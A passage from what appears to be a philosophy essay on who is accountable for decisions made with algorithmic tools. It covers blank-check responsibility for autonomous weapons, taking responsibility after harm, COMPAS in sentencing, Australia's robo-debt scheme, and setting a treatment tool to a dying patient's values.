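If ownership is sometimes dispensable, a person might agree to be accountable without it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose this for weapons that choose their own targets. A senior commander or politician would give a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons did. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' misconduct even if she did nothing to cause it. They argue that if nobody will accept these terms, the army should not use the weapons.

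Kiener objects that blame implies fault. If the commander was careless, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything. If she took every reasonable care, her signature cannot make blame appropriate, just as people cannot make themselves worthy of hatred by saying they are. Punishment raises the same problem because it expresses blame. The law does punish some offences without proof of fault, but these are mostly minor ones, and a conviction for killing civilians would carry a terrible stigma.

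This is persuasive about blame but less so about other sanctions. A hospital director could agree to resign, or a company to pay compensation, if a program injured patients, without anyone having to think them guilty. An advance agreement can therefore provide one part of accountability, sanctions without blame. Zeiser mentions the blank cheque as an option when people mainly want someone to blame or hold liable.

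Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable, either in advance or after the harm. He compares this to making a promise. By saying that she takes responsibility, a person acquires new duties, such as explaining what happened, apologising and trying to prevent it from happening again. Victims have an interest in being owed these things. Only people involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way, because an apology from a stranger would mean little. Employers could make taking responsibility a condition of certain jobs. Kiener admits that if they leave it voluntary, there is no guarantee that anyone will come forward.

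Someone who takes responsibility afterwards thus becomes answerable for the decision, which is less than being accountable for it. Neither proposal makes the original decision express the volunteer's values. Suppose a hospital director takes responsibility for the melanoma that the accredited program missed. She can find out that the threshold was 5%, explain it to the patient and apologise. But if he asks why missing a cancer should count as 19 times as bad as a needless operation, she can only repeat the manufacturer's reasons, unless she has considered the question herself.

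Agreeing in advance to accept the consequences gives a director a strong reason to ask how the program weighs the risks while she can still refuse to use it. If she asks and agrees with the answer, the hospital's policy becomes partly her own. But the weighting does not become that of the doctors who follow the program until they, too, know what it is.

### A sentencing judge

Whose values should govern a decision depends on the decider's role. In sentencing, the public's values should set the limits through legislation, and the judge should use her own judgement within them. Legislatures leave her a range because they cannot foresee everything that makes one burglary worse than another.

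In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera argues that tools like COMPAS infringe a defendant's right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer would not solve this. Sabera bases the argument on negative retributivism, the view that courts must never punish people more than they deserve. A statistical risk is not something a defendant has done, so it is hard to see how it could make him deserve more punishment. Daly is more hopeful in *Artificial Administration in Action*, and describes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Loomis* ruling on COMPAS as an attempt to fit the tool into the moral judgement that sentencing requires.

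Letting each judge adjust the tool would make her sentences more her own, but would probably do harm overall. If judges chose different thresholds for "high risk", the same defendant could be rated high risk in one courtroom but not in another. Sentences would still vary from judge to judge, but the variation would look scientific. It would be better for the courts to agree on a setting, publish it and let a judge depart from it in individual cases if she gives her reasons. An appeal court could then review her value judgement and correct it if necessary.

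### A benefits officer

The public's values should govern almost everything a benefits officer does. She may think the rules too generous or too mean, but claimants are entitled to what the law provides. If she could adjust how much a program counted people's savings, she would be changing the law for everyone on her list. Letting her adjust the program would therefore do harm, although ministers should be able to change it openly when the law changes.

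Officials who follow a program may still fail to apply the public's rules. Daly calls Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which demanded repayments from benefit recipients, a straightforward failure to respect the norms of administrative justice. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income. Officers needed the time and authority to check the facts and cancel debts that people did not owe, but they did not need to put more of their own values into these decisions.

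Some rules require judgement, for example about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Binns warns that it can be unfair if human judgement is available in some cases but not others. If officers review only the refusals that claimants contest, a mother who missed an appointment because her son was ill will have that reason considered if she writes a good letter, but not if she struggles with forms.

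### A doctor advising a dying patient

When a patient is close to death and able to decide, her own values should govern the decision, because she is the one who has to live through the result.

Suppose treatment would give a woman with cancer ten more months, many of them in hospital, while comfort care would give her six months at home. Let a month at home be worth 1 and a month under treatment be worth *q*. Treatment is then worth 10*q* and comfort care 6, so treatment is better only if *q* is more than 0.6.

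| | Months | Value if *q* is 0.8 (the doctor's view) | Value if *q* is 0.4 (the patient's view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Comfort care | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A tool that matched the doctor's priorities would recommend treatment, while one that matched the patient's would recommend comfort care. An adjustable tool could help a great deal here, as long as the doctor sets it to the patient's priorities rather than her own.

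The doctor's advice can still be her own. She might choose treatment if she were ill, but advise this patient against it because she believes people should decide how to spend their last months. She knows how the considerations behind the advice were weighed and accepts that weighing as right for this patient. Zeiser's condition that users endorse a tool's values as their own should probably allow for this. A benefits officer's decisions can be her own in a similar way if she knows the rules and accepts the legislature's right to make them, even if she would have written them differently.

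An adjustable tool could also do harm at the bedside. A frightened patient may have no settled view about *q*, or may change her mind after a bad night. A doctor who asks her for a number and reads out the answer skips the conversation that might have helped her work out what she wants. The doctor and patient could instead look at what the tool recommends for several values of *q* and talk about which months would be worth having. Some patients would rather not decide at all. If the patient asks what the doctor would do in her place, she is inviting the doctor to apply his or her own values, and the doctor will need to know what those values are.
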